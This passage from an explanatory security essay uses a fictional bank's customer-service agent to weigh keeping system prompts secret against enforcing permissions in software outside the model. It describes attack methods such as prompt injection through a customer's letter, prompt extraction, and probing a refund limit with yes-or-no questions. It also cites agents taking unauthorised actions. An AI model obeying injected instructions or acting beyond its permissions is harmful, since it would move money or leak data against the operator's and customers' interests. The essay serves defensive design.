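The two effects cancel out unless the defender tests with information that attackers lack, in which case the chance is *K*/(λ*t*). Anderson expects outside testers of commercial software to outnumber the insiders so heavily that this advantage soon disappears. The invented bank has no crowd of friendly outsiders testing its agent, so it could benefit from testing with the full system prompt and keeping the prompt private.

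The model also depends on two assumptions, that flaws are independent and that the defender fixes each one as soon as someone finds it. Neither fits language models well. A single trick can work in many situations, as the fake control panel in Dziemian and colleagues' contest did, and an operator who rents a model can't retrain it. Anderson gives an older example of related flaws, in the processors that banks use to protect cash-machine PINs. For years, few outsiders studied them, which delayed attacks but didn't make the processors any stronger. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective.

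Some evidence comes from real attacks on ordinary software. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* reports that attacks on fully disclosed flaws spread faster and reached more targets than attacks on flaws disclosed in a more limited way. In a summary for LSE, the researchers add that the total number of attacks was about the same, because attacks on fully disclosed flaws also ended sooner. They infer that disclosure sped up countermeasures. A leaked system prompt would have the same benefit only if the operator could fix the weaknesses it revealed.

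In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, Swire (2001) tried to explain why soldiers value secrecy so much more than programmers do. Swire's example is a pit covered with leaves. It may well catch the first intruder, but it won't catch anyone who has seen it or heard about it. The value of hiding a defence therefore depends on how many times attackers can try, how much they learn from each attempt, and how easily they can tell one another.

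By this test, the bank gains little from hiding the rules of its customer-service agent. Any customer can keep trying requests, see from the replies which ones work, and post the results online. Hiding the rules makes more sense for an internal agent that outsiders can't practise on.

Swire's account drew an objection that also applies to AI systems. The security researcher Dave Aitel pointed out that an attacker who has a program can run it as often as necessary, so the attack on the real victim need not be the first attempt. Aitel (2004), *Re: Security & Obscurity*, a message to a security mailing list, quotes Swire's reply that this isn't possible when the program runs on someone else's computer and the attacker has only occasional access. Most AI products fall between these cases, since the model runs on someone else's computer but anyone can open an account.

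A reviewer on Shostack + Friends Blog objected that it is hard to estimate how much an attacker learns from each attempt. An operator can at least reduce this by making refusals vaguer, though vaguer refusals are also less useful to honest customers.

### Comparing the bank's secrets

Kerckhoffs and Swire suggest some practical questions to ask about each kind of private material. An operator should know whether outsiders can work it out anyway, whether a leak can be undone by changing it, and what harm it could do besides helping someone manipulate the model:

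| Material | Can an outsider work it out? | Can the operator change it after a leak? | What else can it expose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Many of its rules, by using the product | The wording easily, the policy rarely | Any passwords or access keys in the text |
| Tool schemas | Often, from documentation or the agent's behaviour | Names easily, functions slowly | Internal addresses and approval limits |
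| Fine-tuning data | The general style, but few exact examples | Only for future models | Personal data about customers and staff |
| Conversation logs | Very little | No | Personal data, credentials, and often the prompt and schemas |
| Filter settings | Roughly, by testing | Thresholds quickly, the method slowly | Attacks that the filter misses |
| Random markers | No, if they are long enough | Yes, with every request | Nothing |

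The logs are the most important to protect because they can contain facts that a customer can't change after a leak, such as her date of birth or a hospital stay, as well as passwords, which she can change. The bank can limit the damage by removing credentials before it writes each entry and by deleting old entries on a schedule. Removing and deleting data conflicts to some extent with David C's advice to consider logging full inputs and outputs to catch attackers. A reasonable compromise is to keep the full record for a short time, in a store that only the monitoring team can open. Developers who need realistic requests for testing could invent them, which would have avoided the leak at Together AI.

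Fine-tuning data also need protection mainly for privacy, since there is little evidence so far that they help anyone jailbreak a model. Kerckhoffs's principle is hard to apply to them because, as Hall and colleagues observe, a model's training data determine how it behaves, whereas ordinary software keeps its design separate from the private data it handles. The bank therefore can't let outsiders inspect this part of the design without exposing its customers' private data. Removing names may not be enough to protect those customers, because researchers have identified people in supposedly anonymous data released by AOL and Netflix.

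Once the bank has removed any credentials, its system prompt and schemas are much less sensitive. They can still save an attacker effort, as the tests on coding agents showed. But removing a tool the agent doesn't need would help the bank more than hiding the tool's name, because a manipulated model can call any tool it has.

Filter settings are easier to keep secret if the filter doesn't react visibly. Swire contrasts the pit with a hidden camera, which an intruder can pass many times without learning where it is. A filter that immediately blocks a message works like the pit, since the attacker can reword the message and try again. A monitor that silently marks a conversation for review is more like the camera. The bank could hold any suspicious credit for a few hours without telling the customer why it looked suspicious. But if the bank always closes an account after the third suspicious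 message, attackers will soon learn to send no more than two.

Secrecy matters for such settings even if the filter is well designed. Hall and colleagues note that publishing the measure a system relies on can make it easier to game, and they see no good parallel in conventional security. If a fraud score depends partly on how quickly a customer asks for a second refund, a fraudster who knows this can wait before asking. The bank can't repair the score by making the software check it more strictly, because the score is useful only while fraudsters don't adapt to it.

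### Why a random marker can act as a key

The random markers that some operators place around a user's text come closest to what Kerckhoffs meant by a key. The bank's software can choose a new marker for every request, and the agent works equally well with any of them. The bank can't randomize a refund limit in the same way, because the limit has to match what the bank is willing to pay.

This also makes a rule much easier to guess. A marker of 16 random case-sensitive letters and digits has 62^16, or about 5 × 10^28, possible values, and a wrong guess gives no hint about the right one. A refund limit that is a multiple of $5 and no higher than $200 has only 40 possible values. If the agent truthfully answers whether it would refund a given amount, each answer can rule out about half of the remaining values, so an attacker needs at most six questions to find the limit.

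Changing the marker also makes knowledge of the old one useless to an attacker. Swire suggests that a defender could similarly fill in old pits and dig new ones at random between attacks, so that even a perfect map from the last attack would be no help.

How often the marker has to change depends on the attack. Changing it every session is enough to stop a stranger from copying it into a letter, because the stranger writes the letter before the session starts. The bank needs a new marker for every request only if a user might get the model to reveal the current one.

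Even a marker that stays secret is weaker than an encryption key. Encryption software can't unscramble a message without the right key, but a model only reads the marker and may obey an injection that has the wrong one or none at all. David C therefore lists marking external text among the measures that make injection harder, not those that prevent it.

The bank can get the full benefit of a key by having software check it. When a supervisor approves a credit above $100, the payment system could create a single-use code, tie it to that account and amount, and check it before paying. The model would never see the code. An attacker who had read every approval note in the leaked logs could still write a convincing fake and persuade the model that a supervisor had agreed, but the payment system would not pay without a valid code.

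### Permissions outside the model

OWASP recommends essentially this in place of a secret prompt. It advises operators to keep credentials and permission structures out of the prompt and to have software outside the model check what each user may do. Those checks should be deterministic (the same request always gets the same answer) and leave a record for auditors. If an agent's tasks need different levels of access, OWASP recommends splitting the tasks between several agents and giving each agent only the access it needs (*least privilege*).

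The advice on prompts now applies to other hidden context too. DeepStrike's *OWASP LLM Top 10 vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that the edition OWASP published in August widened "System Prompt Leakage" into "Hidden Context Exposure". SecureFlag's *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM* explains that hidden context typically includes tool schemas and retrieved policy text. The bank's internal page on fees would therefore count as hidden context, along with its system prompt.

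Cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the UK take a similar view. In their joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), they tell organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data, and to use agents only for low-risk tasks. Under that advice, the bank might let its agent explain a fee but not move money.

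One of the agencies' scenarios is close to the bank's situation. A company's support agent looks up customers' accounts through internal tools, and the company checks the agent's permissions only when the system starts. An attacker takes over a third-party scheduling component. Because the agent still relies on the old permission decisions, the attacker uses it to reach sensitive account functions, then moves on to the billing and refund agents. The attacker needs no secret wording. Checking permissions at every request would have blocked access to those functions, and separating the agents would have contained the damage.

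Under this advice, the model in the bank's crediting tool would propose only an amount and a reason code. The bank's software would take the account number from the customer's login, not from the model, so an injection couldn't redirect the money to a stranger. The software would then count the refunds already made that year and compare the amount with the limit. Even an attacker who knew all these checks couldn't get past them by manipulating the model.

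Prompt injection creates a further difficulty because the text a model reads may not come from the person who logged in. Security specialists use the term *confused deputy* for a program that someone tricks into misusing its authority. David C describes language models as "inherently confusable" and recommends a rule from an online discussion: while a model processes text from some party, it should have only that party's privileges. For example, a bank's agent reading a stranger's letter should be able to do only what the bank would let the stranger do.

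Strictly applied, this would prevent the agent from giving any refund after reading a hospital letter. The bank could avoid this by using two agents. One would read the letter without access to any tools and return only the dates of the stay. The other would have the crediting tool and receive the dates but never the letter. Software between them would have to reject anything that wasn't a date, or the letter's author could pass an instruction to the second agent in place of a date. But the second agent couldn't respond to anything unusual in the letter.

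None of this prevents abuse that stays within the permissions. A customer who has read the fee page can invent a hospital stay, and the software can't detect the lie. But the bank can work out how much it would lose. With late fees of $35 and no proof required for refunds totaling less than $100, a liar could get two refunds a year instead of one. If 1,000 customers did this, the bank would lose an extra $35,000 a year. It could accept that loss or ask for proof every time, and neither option depends on keeping the rule secret.

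Permissions also don't stop an agent from giving a customer false information. The attacks Chen and colleagues tested succeeded far more often when they only had to change the agent's answer, so an operator still needs a model that resists manipulation.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on August 20, 2026, after several incidents in which AI models did things nobody had authorised. Formal guidance will eventually replace it. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the NCSC recommends tightly controlled access, human oversight and *sandboxing*, which means running the agent in an environment that limits what it can reach.

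### Should operators publish their system prompts?

An operator that has to assume its prompt will leak might as well consider publishing it. Anthropic has published the system prompts of its Claude apps since 2024. xAI began publishing Grok's in May 2025, after the chatbot started bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt.

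The Grok case shows why outsiders might want to read a prompt. A few lines can change what a chatbot tells millions of people, and outsiders who can't read those lines see only the strange replies, not the cause. Hall and colleagues argue more broadly, from the history of computer security, that most people who use encryption couldn't evaluate it but benefit because experts can. They also mention the idea that people have a right to know about decisions that affect them. A bank customer who is refused a refund has a fair claim to see the rule, even if she couldn't follow the rest of the prompt.

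A published prompt is only useful for this if it matches the one in the product. Outsiders can roughly check the match by extracting the product's prompt, and the text Zheng and colleagues extracted from Grok was close to the published version. But developers who train a model to protect its prompt also make it harder for outsiders to verify the version they publish.

The commercial argument for secrecy is strongest for small companies whose product is mostly a good prompt on a rented model, because a rival with the prompt could copy the product. Hall and colleagues discuss the common worry that too much disclosure would discourage companies from investing in AI, and point out that industry made the same argument against openness in security.

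Publishing also saves attackers the work of extraction, which matters more now that the leading companies' newest models are harder to extract from. Publication may therefore weaken an operator's security more than it used to, though still not by much if software enforces the important limits.

An operator can publish some of its instructions and withhold others. The bank could publish the rules that apply to customers and the general instructions for the agent's behavior, with a dated record of every change. It would have good reason to withhold the signs of fraud the agent looks for, because they stop working once fraudsters know them. The case for publishing nearly all of the prompt seems stronger for a general-purpose chatbot used by millions, since the public has more at stake and the prompt should contain few details of that kind.

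### The day the bank's prompt and logs leak

If the bank learns that a stranger has copied its agent's system prompt, tool schemas and three months of conversation logs, it should first cancel every password and access key in the material that it controls. It should do this immediately, because the thieves Dragos observed tried some stolen keys within hours. The bank can't cancel credentials for other services that customers typed into the chat, so it should warn those customers.

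The bank also needs to check what has already been done under the agent's identity. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance warns about keys that never change or that several agents share. Someone who steals one can act as a trusted agent and leave records that look legitimate. The bank's staff should therefore compare the agent's recent actions with customers' actual requests instead of trusting any entry that carries the agent's name.

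If the identity check relies on facts that appear in the logs, the bank has to change it the same day. The bank could ask customers to confirm requests in the app on a phone they have already registered. It should tell the affected customers what leaked and warn them about letters that mention real details of their disputes.

The agent can stay online if the payment system checks every credit against the bank's limits. If only the prompt limits refunds, the bank should take away the crediting tool and send those requests to staff until it has built the checks. An operator that can't tell which applies should switch the agent off. The NCSC advises having an emergency shutdown ready for an agent that behaves unexpectedly, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC: AI agents need emergency shutdown safeguard*.

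The bank can then retest the system on the assumption that the attacker knows everything in the leak. The quickest test is to bypass the model and send calls straight to the tools with the agent's permissions. This applies David C's advice that designers consider the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. If the payment system accepts a credit to the wrong account, no improvement to the prompt will make the agent safe.

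Next, testers should use the leaked files to attack the whole agent, revising each attack after it fails. They can start with any successful manipulations in the logs, because the thief can read those too. Another tester should try to pass the new identity check using only a customer's logged conversations. Any comparison with testers who haven't seen the files can wait until the bank has fixed the problems these tests find.

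Much of the leaked material can stay unchanged. Rewriting the prompt would probably achieve little, because in Xie and colleagues' tests a related version helped attackers as much as the exact one, and a hurried rewrite could introduce new mistakes. The refund rules can stay if the bank can afford the false claims. Renaming the tools would barely hinder an attacker and would inconvenience the bank's developers. The fine-tuned model can stay in use, since replacing it would not undo the leak of the logs.

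If the bank planted a false reason code in its schemas before the leak, it should make sure the payment system rejects the code but leave it in the schemas, where it can still expose anyone who uses the leak.
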